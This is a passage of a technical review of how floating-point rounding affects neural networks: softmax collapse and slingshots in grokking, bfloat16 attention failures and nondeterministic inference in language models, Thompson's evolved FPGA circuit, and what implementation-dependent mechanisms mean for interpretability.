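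Barron and colleagues repeated the comparison between the standard and corrected losses on four tasks with $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$ and some weight decay. The tasks were addition modulo 31, addition modulo 113, and $a^2+b^2$ and $a^3+b$ modulo 97. The standard loss in float32 produced spikes on all four once the margin reached the threshold. The corrected loss in float32 behaved like the standard loss in float64 and reached 100% test accuracy. Using float64 and correcting the loss have little in common except that both avoid absorption here, so their similar results are good evidence that absorption caused the spikes.

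### When the spikes help or hurt

Earlier experiments had often linked slingshots to better generalization. With the corrected loss, the slingshots disappeared and the networks generalized at least as well. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay and the default $\varepsilon$, networks trained with the corrected loss grokked faster on all five seeds and reached a test accuracy of 100%, compared with 94% for the standard loss.

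The damage was greater without weight decay. A two-layer network learning $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97 performed almost identically with both losses until about step 1,250, when test accuracy was 61%. Then the standard loss reached the float32 threshold, and a single spike cut accuracy to 23%. With the corrected loss, accuracy rose smoothly to 85%. On $a^3+b$, a spike cut accuracy from 60% to 21%.

These runs are a cleaner test than StableMax of the claim that rounding can stop generalization, because the loss is unchanged in exact arithmetic. However, Barron and colleagues do not report results for the corrected loss without weight decay in the hardest case, the smallest training set of Prieto and colleagues, where even float64 did not produce grokking. Their runs without weight decay also used $\varepsilon = 10^{-16}$, which lets Adam turn extremely small gradients into full-sized steps. Spikes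 may do less harm at the default $\varepsilon$.

Weight decay seems to do more than prevent softmax collapse. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, networks took much longer to grok with weaker weight decay, and they did not grok at all without some form of regularization. Softmax collapse may explain some of the failures, but rounding did not stop the networks that eventually grokked with weak weight decay.

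Barron and colleagues suggest that spikes appear helpful in networks that have layer normalization before the output layer and no weight decay. Layer normalization cancels the size of the weights before it, so doubling them leaves the logits unchanged. But it halves the effect of each later update, because a step of a given length turns a longer weight vector through a smaller angle. If each spike enlarges the weights, it acts as an accidental cut in the learning rate, which often helps late in training.

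This interpretation is based on earlier results, not a new experiment. Thilak and colleagues had suggested almost the opposite, that slingshots help by stopping the growth of the last layer's weights. Both could be true because they concern different layers. A direct test would be to train a network with layer normalization on the corrected loss, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. If the falling rate brought the same benefit as the spikes, the interpretation would be much stronger.

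The sparse-parity runs in *the slingshot helps with learning* don't fit the pattern well, since slingshots usually lowered the test loss even with weight decay. In one run, resetting AdamW's averages before each slingshot weakened the spikes, and the network ended with a much higher test loss. But the post doesn't measure softmax collapse, so these spikes may have had another cause.

### One case in which rounding may have helped

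Truong provides the only direct comparison here in which a network grokked sooner with the rounding error than without it. It comes from the experiments with a fixed total weight size, on addition modulo 59. The reference size was that of an unconstrained network at the moment it grokked. Truong then trained networks with weights 15% and 25% larger in float32 and repeated both settings in float64:

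| Weight size | Float32: median steps to grok | Float64: median steps to grok | Examples collapsed in float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% larger | 12,750 | 12,160 | 0% |
| 25% larger | 25,400 | Not reached by 60,000 | 31% |

At 15%, no examples collapsed in either format and the times were nearly equal, so softmax collapse did not contribute to the delay that the larger weights caused.

At 25%, the float32 networks grokked at least 34,600 steps sooner. Truong leaves this result out, which is reasonable for a study of how weight size affects grokking without numerical error. But the networks did generalize, since Truong counts a network as having grokked only when it gets at least 90% of the test pairs right.

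Across the sizes without collapse, the time to grok grew roughly exponentially with weight size. Extending that trend to 25% predicts about 27,000 steps, close to the 25,400 that Truong observed in float32, so the float32 time is not surprisingly early. The float64 result departs from the trend. Perhaps the delay in exact arithmetic rises much more steeply at this size, and rounding happened to offset the rise. The trend may also not extend to 25%, since it was fitted only to sizes up to 15%.

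The study used 12 seeds per setting, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for a single pair of runs. But the float64 runs changed the precision of the whole calculation, not only of the loss, so they don't show that softmax collapse made the difference. The setting is also artificial. In a separate test, Truong continued training identical copies of a network that had memorized its data. Copies whose weights could shrink grokked after a median of 4,225 further steps, compared with 7,200 for copies whose weights were held at their current size and 24,162 for those held 15% above it. So ordinary weight decay would tend to move a network out of the range where the rounding error seemed to help.

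This result comes from one weight size on one task, so it is weak evidence that rounding error can speed up generalization, especially since the corrected loss was faster on all five seeds in the comparison by Barron and colleagues. But it does count against the idea that the error always slows grokking. The obvious next experiment is to repeat the 25% setting in float32 with the corrected loss. If those networks also failed to grok within 60,000 steps, softmax collapse would probably be why the original ones succeeded.

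## Rounding error in large language models

Language models are far larger than the networks in the grokking experiments, and they are trained on most of their text only once or a few times. Rounding error has still made training runs fail, and it often changes the text that a trained model generates. These effects don't show that a large model uses rounding error to compute, the way Murphy's classifiers did.

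### Tokens with zero loss

Softmax collapse also occurs in language models. Liu and colleagues trained a GPT model with 110 million parameters on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. They used AdamW without weight decay for 100,000 steps of 131,072 tokens each, or about 13 billion tokens. They ran the network in bfloat16 but computed the loss in float32. In each step, roughly 4,000 tokens, or 3%, had a loss of exactly zero.

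This takes extreme confidence, because the model chooses among 50,304 tokens. If all the wrong tokens had equal logits, the correct token's logit would have to be about 27 higher to reach the float32 threshold.

The tokens that collapsed most often included the full stop, the comma, "to" and "of", but also "example", "org" and "last". The last three are not among the most common English words, but they are easy to predict because web pages repeat phrases such as "example.org", and forms that ask for a "first name" usually ask for a "last name" too. Text like this can push a model past the threshold without the long repetition of a grokking experiment.

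In image classifiers, softmax collapse set off the feedback loop behind slingshots, and computing the loss at higher precision slowed the growth of the logits. In the language model, higher precision made the logits grow faster. After 100,000 steps, the mean logit was 183 with the loss in float32 and 498 in float64.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to unequal token frequencies. Their image classes were balanced, but in text a few tokens appear very often while most of the vocabulary is rare. They argue that this imbalance can give the last layer's weight vectors a large average, $\bar W$, even without rounding error. Adam rescales the gradient of each parameter separately, so its steps need not sum to zero even when the gradients do. The features and $\bar W$ then reinforce each other in the same direction and raise the logits, whereas softmax collapse drives them in opposite directions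 and lowers the logits. On this account, rounding error in float32 partly offsets the growth of the logits, and using float64 removes that offset.

Removing $\bar W$ from the last layer stabilized the logits, as the explanation predicts. But removing it would stop the growth whether or not rounding had been limiting it. A more direct test would be to train in float32 with the corrected cross-entropy of Barron and colleagues. If softmax collapse was limiting the growth, the logits should then grow about as fast as they did in float64.

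A more precise loss can lead to a large shift common to all logits. This shift leaves the exact probabilities unchanged, but it makes the logits less precise, because bfloat16 numbers are 1 apart between 128 and 256 and 2 apart between 256 and 512. If the last layer outputs bfloat16, as is common in this kind of training, two logits near 498 can differ only by a multiple of 2, and a difference of 2 makes one token 7.4 times as likely as the other.

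The upward drift also conflicts with earlier work by Wortsman and colleagues, who reported logits falling rapidly towards negative infinity. A fall would fit the feedback loop better. Liu and colleagues could not reproduce it with GPT-2 models of 19 million and 150 million parameters in two software frameworks. They suspect that it depends on Google's own chips and software, or on details missing from the published description.

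### How biased rounding makes training fail

Rounding can also ruin a training run completely. The best-explained case concerns attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It scores every pair of tokens by multiplying one token's query with the other's key. If a token's scores are $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ and the values are $v_1, \ldots, v_n$, its output is

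$$o = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = e^{s_j - \max_i s_i}.$$

Flash Attention is a widely used algorithm that computes attention in blocks to save memory. For more than two years, users had reported that GPT-2 models trained with it in bfloat16 could learn normally for thousands of steps before the loss exploded. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2026) traced one such failure to its source. They replayed the same batches in the same order in every run, so that only the arithmetic differed.

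Replacing Flash Attention with ordinary attention in the second layer alone helped, but turning off the division into blocks did not. Computing only the sum $\sum_j w_jv_j$ in float32 also helped, so the problem was the rounding of this sum.

The rounding goes wrong when two tokens share the highest score. Both then have a weight of exactly $e^0 = 1$, so multiplying by it leaves their values unchanged, with only 8 significant bits. In Qiu and Yao's example, the two values for one feature are $-2.40625$ and $-2.296875$. Their sum, $-4.703125$, is an odd multiple of 1/64. The bfloat16 numbers between $-8$ and $-4$ are 1/32 apart, so the sum lies exactly halfway between two of them.

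On its own, the tie would round to the even neighbour, $-4.6875$. But the other tokens had already added about $-0.0009$, which breaks the tie because the program adds in float32 and converts only the final result to bfloat16. The total of $-4.70399$ rounds to $-4.71875$, an error of $-0.0148$.

Ties normally round up about as often as down. Here almost all the values for the feature were negative, so the small remainder was negative too and broke the ties in the same direction. If half of such sums are ties, each tie has an error of about $-0.0148$, while each of the other sums loses only the remainder, an error of $+0.0009$. The average error is then about $-0.007$ instead of zero.

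This error reaches the weights through backpropagation. For each token $T$, Flash Attention computes a number $\delta_T$ by multiplying the token's output by the gradient of that output, feature by feature, and adding the products. In the affected features, both the rounding error and the gradient tended to be negative. Their product was positive, so $\delta_T$ came out too large on average. The resulting error in the gradient of the query weights is

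$$\nabla_{\text{float32}} - \nabla_{\text{bfloat16}} = \alpha \sum_T \big(\delta_T^{\text{bfloat16}} - \delta_T^{\text{float32}}\big)\,\bar k_T x_T^\top,$$

where $x_T$ is the layer's input for the token, $\bar k_T$ is the average of the keys weighted by attention, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The superscripts give the precision of the attention output used to compute $\delta_T$.

Each token thus contributes a matrix, $\bar k_Tx_T^\top$, multiplied by the token's error in $\delta_T$. Qiu and Yao found that these matrices were similar across tokens and training steps. In the 100 steps they examined before the failure, the running total of the errors also stayed positive. With unrelated matrices or random error signs, the contributions would mostly have cancelled. Instead, the updates kept adding roughly the same matrix to the query weights, which grew abnormally until the loss exploded.

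Their remedy relies on the fact that, in exact arithmetic, subtracting the same number from every score does not change the softmax result. When several tokens share the highest score and it is positive, the remedy subtracts a multiple of that score, such as twice its value. When the shared score is negative, it subtracts nothing. If two tokens share a score of 3, for example, both weights become $e^{3-6} \approx 0.05$ instead of 1. Multiplying a value by such a weight gives a number with more binary digits, so rounding ties are rare and the errors have no preferred direction. Subtracting a small fixed constant is not enough, because it introduces a new systematic error.

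With this change, a small GPT-2 model trained for 600,000 steps without an explosion with either of two optimizers, and a medium-sized one trained stably for 100,000 steps. Because the old and new formulas are equal in exact arithmetic, this is strong evidence that rounding caused the failure. Qiu and Yao found consistent results on NVIDIA and Huawei chips, but they analysed one failure in GPT-2 and caution that larger models or 8-bit formats may fail for other reasons.

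### Harmless absorption in attention

Attention also loses small terms to absorption, usually with little effect. In a long text, a few tokens often receive nearly all the attention, so most of the exponentials may be too small to change the sum in the softmax.

Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, prove a limit on the resulting error. Let $u = 2^{-p}$, where $p$ is the precision, and suppose that $a$ of the $n$ exponentials are smaller than about $u/2$ times the largest. If the program adds the exponentials one at a time, starting with the largest, the relative error of every attention weight is at most about

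$$(n - a + 2)\,u + (\text{total weight of the } a \text{ absorbed tokens}).$$

A previous bound was about $(n+3)u$, which grows with the length of the text. The new bound is smaller because an absorbed term leaves the running sum unchanged. The only error is the loss of the term itself, whereas every other addition can introduce a new rounding error.

Their example has a million tokens, but only 100 have exponentials large enough to avoid absorption. The other exponentials are $10^{-10}$ times $u$. In float32, the relative error is at most about $140u$, or less than 0.001%, including an allowance for subtracting the largest score first. A bound that counted all million terms would be about 6%.

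The order of addition matters because small terms are absorbed only once the sum is large. In trained models, the sum often becomes large early because of attention sinks, where most of the attention goes to the first few tokens. Without a sink, the largest score tends to be near the end, and a program could add the terms in reverse so that the largest comes early. Budzinskiy and colleagues describe such concentrated attention as typical of trained models, but their proof does not establish how often absorption occurs.

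Absorption does more damage in the loss than in attention, because the correct class's gradient consists entirely of the small terms that rounding removes. Attention uses the softmax weights themselves, which barely change when rounding removes a term of $10^{-10}$ from their denominator.

### Same weights, different answers

Rounding still matters after training. At a temperature of 0, a language model always picks the most probable next token, so in exact arithmetic the same prompt would always produce the same text. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that the language model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when asked 1,000 times at this temperature to "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

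The difference came from the other requests the server was handling. Programs for matrix multiplication and attention divide up long sums in a way that depends partly on the number of inputs in the batch. A busier server may therefore add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the last bits of the result. The chip itself is deterministic for a typical matrix multiplication, so repeating one with the same batch gives exactly the same bits.

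When Thinking Machines Lab switched to programs that use the same order of operations for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These programs were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test on a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the slowdown from about 62% to 34%.

A change in the last bits affects the text only if two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Once one token differs, the model generates the rest of its answer from different text.

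One study tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics chip, two chip counts and three batch sizes. The largest effects were in models that write out long chains of reasoning. For one of these, a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, more than 90% of the answers to the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500 diverged at some point between set-ups in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in float32.

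On the harder AIME'24 competition problems, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation across set-ups of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16, 5.74 in float16 and zero in float32. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three of them. On MATH500 in bfloat16, the model's reasoning diverged between set-ups on nearly all the problems, but the standard deviation in accuracy was only about 1 point.

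Yuan and colleagues also wrote a program that gets most of the benefit of running everything in float32 but uses 34% less memory. It stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts them to float32 for each calculation, which kept divergence below 3.4%.

Rounding differences spread more easily when the model does not choose a single token at each step. In Soft Thinking, the model feeds a weighted mixture of tokens back into itself, so a small difference can pass to the next step even when no two tokens are nearly tied. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on 256 school mathematics problems. Changing the batch size from 16 to 8 changed 21% of the answers. When both runs received the same recorded mixtures, only 6% changed, so most of the effect came from the feedback.

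The answer changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, on only 6.2% of the problems, so most of the changes were from one wrong answer to another. This is less surprising because the model solved only 22% to 30% of the problems in this test.

Small rounding differences between programs can also disrupt further training. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates a model's answers while another computes the gradients, and the two may round differently. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's reward collapsed partway through training when the researchers left this mismatch uncorrected. It did not collapse when they applied a standard correction or when both programs produced bit-for-bit identical results.

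### Sensitivity without use

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) examined rounding at a finer scale by making tiny changes to the input vectors of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, running in float32. Most of the changes had no effect on the final vector from which the model computes its logits, but a few made it jump. At this scale the executed function is a step function, like $(x+1)-1$ computed in floating point.

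They also adjusted an input until two tokens were almost exactly tied, then mapped which one scored higher as they changed the input by up to $10^{-8}$ in two directions. The higher-scoring token differed between about 16% of pairs of neighbouring points, and each map contained about 800 separate regions. The tie was artificial, since the best token would normally have a clear lead for the original prompt, "The capital of France is". With much larger changes to the input, of size 0.1, the steps no longer dominated, and the response broadly followed the model's ordinary derivatives.

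Rounding therefore gives large models nonlinear behaviour that their formulas do not contain, but these experiments do not show that the models use it. A model that relied on rounding error to compute should perform worse without it, as Murphy's MNIST classifier did. To test a language model in the same way, one could run the same weights at higher precision and compare average accuracy. The spread between set-ups is not enough to settle this, because answers can change from one set-up to another and still be equally good on average.

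Changing the batch size is not an adequate test either. It changes the errors that depend on the order of addition but not the rounding of each multiplication, which is the kind Murphy's best activation function used.

None of the studies described here has found a large language model whose abilities depend on numerical error. The closest case is the int8 language model EGG, but it is small, and it is unknown how much it relies on clipping.

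Rounding error is also less useful to large models, since their activation functions already make them nonlinear, and backpropagation does not account for the rounding. A weak dependence on rounding is still possible, because the later layers of a model trained in bfloat16 learn from values that the earlier layers have already rounded. This dependence would appear as a small but consistent loss of accuracy at higher precision, and detecting it would require far more than the 30 problems in AIME'24.

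## Is the mechanism specific to the implementation?

Murphy's best rounding-based MNIST classifier loses most of its accuracy without rounding, so a description of it in real numbers leaves out something essential. The missing part could be a fact about the machine or an unwritten rule that belongs in the description of the program. The usual vocabulary for this question comes from David Marr, who studied vision in brains and computers.

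### Marr's three levels

Marr (1982), in *Vision*, explains information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the procedure, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry it out. One example is the formula $\nabla^2 G * I$, which describes blurring an image $I$ and then picking out sharp changes in brightness. Marr compares it with a piece of the retina, which he believed does roughly this, and a silicon chip that Graham Nudd of Hughes Research Laboratories built for the same purpose. At the most general level, the same description fits the formula, the retina and the chip.

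In his book, Marr answers "Not really" to the question of whether the levels are really independent. What a system computes depends only on the task, but the choice of algorithm also depends on the hardware. Researchers nevertheless often conclude that they can study the upper two levels without the third. An earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), described four levels as "nearly independent". The extra level, between algorithm and hardware, was where an algorithm becomes committed to particular mechanisms.

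In Marr's account, hardware affects which algorithm suits a task. The hardware and its settings have a stronger effect in Foerster's underflow network, because they change what the same written formula computes. This raises the question of whether flush to zero is part of the network's implementation or its algorithm.

### Yes, no, or by degrees

The best argument for calling the mechanism specific to the implementation is that the real-number description of the underflow network is false. OpenAI's post states that deep linear networks in floating-point arithmetic "are not actually linear". A reader who knew the network's formula and all its weights would still get its outputs wrong. The nonlinearity comes from a compiler switch that TensorFlow's developers set for every program built on the framework. Without the switch, the same code and weights would have computed a linear function, so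 a complete explanation of the network has to include how TensorFlow was compiled.

The opposing argument is that flushing is a well-defined function. Once the description includes a rule that replaces every result smaller in magnitude than $2^{-126}$ with zero, wherever TensorFlow did so, any machine, or a person with pencil and paper, can run the network. A machine that keeps subnormals can apply this rule by checking each result and setting the small ones to zero.

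Murphy's experiments show that this works in practice. His networks depended on float16 rounding, but the driver for his graphics chip supported only float16 storage, not float16 arithmetic. He calculated in float32 and rounded each result by writing it to a 16-bit memory location and reading it back. The product of two 11-digit significands has at most 22 digits, so float32 holds it exactly and the only rounding is the one to float16. A sum may be rounded twice, but this never changes the result if the wider format has at least $2p+2$ digits, and float32 has exactly $2 \times 11 + 2 = 24$.

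Murphy also tried an activation function that operates directly on the bits of a number. This function, downshift2, shifts the 16 bits of a float16 number two places to the right, which turns $-1$ into about 0.109 and $1$ into about 0.0004. A network using it classified 94.45% of the MNIST test images correctly. The same shift in bfloat16 would turn $1$ into about $2 \times 10^{-29}$, because the exponent occupies more of the bits. The result depends on the number format, but anyone who knows the format can compute it.

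The int8 language model EGG is the simplest case, because its specification includes the clipping. Sarkar and colleagues include the conversion to int8 in their definition of matrix multiplication. They compare the clipped additions elsewhere in the model to the "hard" versions of tanh and the logistic function, and few people would call a network with hard tanh specific to its implementation.

But it can be hard to know when the description is complete. To reproduce a floating-point network bit for bit, it must specify the order of every addition and the rounding of every intermediate result, which makes it a description of the implementation. Mistakes are possible even with integers. EGG divides by shifting bits, which rounds down, so $-300$ divided by 256 gives $-2$. Integer division in C rounds towards zero and gives $-1$. Someone who moved EGG to other software would have to make it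 round down too, or show that the difference doesn't matter.

The third position is that dependence on the implementation comes in degrees, so researchers should measure it. Foerster's network presumably needs the flush to zero but not the exact order cuBLAS added its products in. A detail belongs in the description of the mechanism to the extent that changing it alone changes the network's behaviour.

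This is the most useful position, and it keeps what is right in the other two. The real-number description of the underflow network is false. The correct description can run on other machines, and measurement shows which details it needs.

### An evolved circuit that used the physics of its chip

Some mechanisms are much harder to write down than a flush to zero. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

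The task was hard because the circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, but the two waves repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells, and 1,800 bits specified what each of the 100 cells did and how it connected to its neighbours.

Evolution began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones and measured the average output voltage. A string scored higher the more this voltage differed between them. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 came from recombining and mutating strings that had scored well.

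After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output. By generation 2,800 it could distinguish the tones, though with some rapid glitches, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The experiment took two to three weeks. Thompson writes that some of the output waveforms along the way would seem absurd to a digital designer. The cells are groups of transistors, and evolution used whatever those transistors did when connected in unusual ways, rather than using the cells as logic gates.

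To find the cells that affected performance, Thompson then traced every connection that could lead to the output, which left about half of the cells. He also used a program to hold cells at constant values, one after another, leaving each fixed if performance did not suffer. Only 32 cells had to be left free to vary.

Some of those 32 cells had no connected path to the output, yet holding certain ones constant caused a short delay or some unwanted pulses. Two signals passed through one cell in the bottom right on their way elsewhere. That cell's own output was not connected to anything, but holding it constant severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggests that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

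Thompson also moved the final population to a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previously fittest string lost about 7% of its fitness, although its configuration bits were the same. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness there, and after 100 more generations the population again contained a perfect circuit. When he moved this population back to the original region, its fittest member got worse, but another worked perfectly.

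The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked over the range of about 10°C, centred on 31°C, that the population had experienced during evolution. At 43°C and at 23.5°C, its output was no longer steady for one of the two tones.

Thompson's circuit is a better example of an implementation-specific mechanism than any of the neural networks. Flush to zero is a one-line rule, so another machine can copy it exactly. Nobody wrote down a rule for what the circuit's unconnected cells did, and an accurate rule might have to include the electrical properties of that particular chip. Still, the dependence is a matter of degree, since the circuit's performance fell by only 7% when it was moved within the chip. The paper does not report a move to another chip.

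Thompson proposed evolving circuits that work in a wider range of conditions by scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. Evolution strategies could do the same for neural networks. If each copy of Foerster's network had been run once with flushing and once without, and given the lower of the two scores, relying on underflow would not have raised its score.

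### Changing one thing at a time

Thompson's move from one region to another is an example of a general test. The experimenter keeps the trained weights and the inputs, changes one feature of the arithmetic and compares the behaviour. For a neural network there are four obvious candidates:

- the precision of the number format;
- the treatment of subnormals;
- the order of addition;
- the kernel, the program that carries out an operation such as matrix multiplication on a given chip.

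A new kernel often changes several things at once, so if the results differ, the experimenter needs a follow-up test to find which change caused it. The experimenter should also run the unchanged program twice, since some programs give different results from run to run.

Accuracy alone can miss a change, because new mistakes may cancel out corrected ones. It helps to count how many answers differ, or to compare the probabilities $p$ and $q$ that the network gives before and after the change:

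$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the probabilities are identical. Sarkar and colleagues converted the weights of a language model, RWKV-7, to int8, then used the divergence to train the int8 version to match the original's probabilities on solutions to school mathematics problems.

For classifiers, a simple measure of dependence is the share of above-chance accuracy that disappears with the change:

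$$r = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{changed}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the change made no difference to accuracy, and 100% means the network does no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on the two image tasks and roughly 50% on chess. The value can be calculated from Murphy's figures because he multiplied the weights of his trained networks out into a single linear layer, which removes the rounding.

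| Activation function | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| grad1 | 67% | 53% | 72% |
| $(x+64)-64$ | 1% | 32% | −1% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The networks in the last row also ran in float16, but removing the rounding made practically no difference, so float16 rounding alone does not make a network depend on it.

On CIFAR-10, a network using the staircase $(x+64)-64$ as its activation function was only 2.5 points more accurate than one with no activation function, but removing the rounding after training lowered its accuracy by almost 11 points. A network's weights can therefore adapt to rounding and come to depend on it, even when a network trained without it would have done about as well.

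Removing an effect shows whether the network needs it, but showing that nothing else about the format matters requires reproducing the effect by other means. For Foerster's network, one could run the trained weights in float64 without the scaling by $2^{125}$ and replace hidden values between $-1/2$ and $1/2$ with zero. If accuracy returned to about 96.7%, the dead zone would be a sufficient explanation. A partial recovery would mean that some other feature of TensorFlow or cuBLAS had contributed.

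The next table applies the test to the main examples. For questions about training, the experimenter cannot keep the final weights and instead reruns training from the same initial weights and data.

| Example | One change | Weights | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underflow network | Keep subnormals everywhere | Kept | Accuracy of a linear classifier or lower | Inferred |
| Underflow network | Different order of addition | Kept | Almost no change | Inferred |
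| Float16 network with grad1 | No rounding | Kept | MNIST accuracy falls from 97% to 39% | Tested |
| Float16 network with grad1 | Processor and software library instead of graphics chip | Kept | Consistent results | Tested |
| Int8 model EGG | No clipping | Kept | Unknown | Not tested |
| Int8 model EGG | Different order of addition in matrix products | Kept | No change | Inferred |
| Grokked network | More precise number format | Kept | Same answers | Inferred |
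| Grokking run without weight decay | Softmax in float64 | Retrained | Test accuracy can rise for longer | Tested |
| Network after a slingshot run | More precise number format | Kept | Same answers | Inferred |
| Slingshot run | Loss in float64 | Retrained | No slingshots | Tested |

The inference about EGG's matrix products is certain, because integer sums are exact. The one about the underflow network is less safe. Adding the numbers in a different order would change the sums very slightly, so values could cross the edge of the dead zone, but only if they were already extremely close to it.

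The grokked network should give the same answers in a different floating-point format because the correct class leads by a wide margin. In the runs by Barron and colleagues with the corrected loss and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, the final margin was about 18. Bfloat16 numbers of that size are 1/8 apart, so switching even to this coarse format would be unlikely to change which logit is largest, unless errors in earlier layers grew a great deal.

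The most important missing test is still the one that keeps subnormals in the underflow network.

### The finished function and the training path

Testing a trained network with its weights kept shows whether it needs numerical error to give its answers, while retraining shows whether training would have gone differently without that error. A positive result on one test does not imply a positive result on the other.

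The distillation experiment by Barron and colleagues, in which a student starts with its teacher's exact weights, isolates the training path unusually well. In exact arithmetic the gradient would be zero, but the standard loss returned a false one whose size depended on the format:

| Format | Size of the false gradient | Effect over 2,000 steps of Adam |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | About $10^{-3}$ | The student drifts away and loses accuracy |
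| float32 | About $10^{-8}$ | A brief jump away from the teacher, then a very small remaining difference |
| float64 | About $10^{-17}$ | None |

Adam's $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ explains the pattern. A steady gradient of that size still produces half a normal step. At the learning rate of 0.002 used here, a gradient of $10^{-17}$ produces a step of about $2 \times 10^{-12}$, which is too small to change a typical float32 weight. Rounding gave the bfloat16 student different weights, but nothing suggests that those weights need rounding to produce their outputs.

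Slingshots also change the course of training, but the abnormal activations that lead to each spike do not persist in the finished network. Liu and colleagues observed that the average features and the logits quickly return to their pre-inflation levels after a spike. They suspect that the large update disrupts an alignment between the weights and patterns in the inputs, and that this alignment had been amplifying the features from layer to layer.

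The direction of an effect on the training path is hard to predict. Computing the loss in float64 removed the slingshots in image classifiers but made a language model's logits grow faster. Experiments on the training path also need many random seeds, because even changing the number of processor threads can decide whether a network groks, as it did in Ootani's small transformers.

In Murphy's networks with grad1, rounding changed the values that passed through the network during training, and every update used smoothed derivatives taken from the rounded function. The trained weights then worked only with the same rounding.

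### Consequences for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network produces its answers. Some of their methods analyse the network's formula as if it were computed exactly, and others run the network in floating point. If the exact function differs much from the one computed in floating point, methods based on the formula can explain a function that the network doesn't compute.

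Multiplying weight matrices together is a common way to see the combined effect of several linear steps, for instance from an input symbol to an output logit. But for the exclusive-or network and Murphy's grad1 classifiers, the combined matrix describes a very different function from the one the network computes. The method was almost exact for Murphy's networks without an activation function. It is therefore safe when the measured dependence on floating-point error is close to zero, which is probably true of most ordinary networks.

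Prieto and colleagues also analyzed the written formula when they applied Fourier analysis to the output weights of a grokked network. This is unlikely to mislead, because softmax collapse affects only training. An explanation of why training found that solution may still need to include softmax collapse.

Researchers use gradients from backpropagation to estimate which inputs or hidden values affected an answer, and these gradients can mislead in a similar way. For grad1, the written formula has a slope of 1.04 everywhere, but the rounded function alternates between slopes of about 0.66 and 1.32. Murphy's MNIST network has four hidden layers, so along a path that crosses four shallow stretches, backpropagation would overestimate the effect about sixfold, since $(1.04/0.66)^4 \approx 6$. Along a path that crosses four steep stretches, it would give little more than a third of the true effect.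 In the underflow network, backpropagation would give a nonzero gradient even for a hidden value in the middle of the dead zone, where small changes do nothing.

Rounding can also corrupt the gradient calculation itself. Barron and colleagues compare a teacher with logits of 2, 1 and 0 and a student whose first two logits differ from the teacher's by $10^{-7}$. In units of $10^{-8}$, the exact gradient is about $(-4.6,\ 4.1,\ 0.5)$. The standard calculation in float32 gives $(-6.0,\ 1.5,\ -0.1)$, so the second entry is far too small and the third has the wrong sign. This error could matter when comparing a model with a very slightly edited copy.

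A remedy is to measure slopes on the running network. The experimenter changes an input slightly, runs the network again and divides the change in the output by the change in the input. The input change has to be larger than the rounding steps and smaller than the distance between the bends of interest. For grad1 between 1/2 and 1, the possible inputs are about 0.0005 apart and the bends a few tenths apart, so a change of 0.02 would work.

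Interventions on hidden values also test which function the network executes. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter records a hidden value while the network processes one input and inserts it while the network processes another. In the exclusive-or network, for example, the experimenter can record $h_1$ on inputs 1 and 0 and insert it into the run on inputs 1 and 1. Under the exact function, the inserted value is $2^{-127}$ and the output should be 1. With flushing, the inserted value is 0 and the output is 2. An output of 2 from this one intervention is enough to rule out the real-number description.

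In the theory of causal abstraction, a simple description of a network is faithful if interventions on its parts have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network. When the machine flushes subnormals to zero, a faithful description of the exclusive-or network has one part that is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and another that is the sum of the inputs. The output is the sum minus twice the first part. If the machine keeps subnormals, the same weights no longer fit this description, because $h_1$ is then proportional to the sum. Whether a causal abstraction is correct can therefore depend on the arithmetic as well as the weights.

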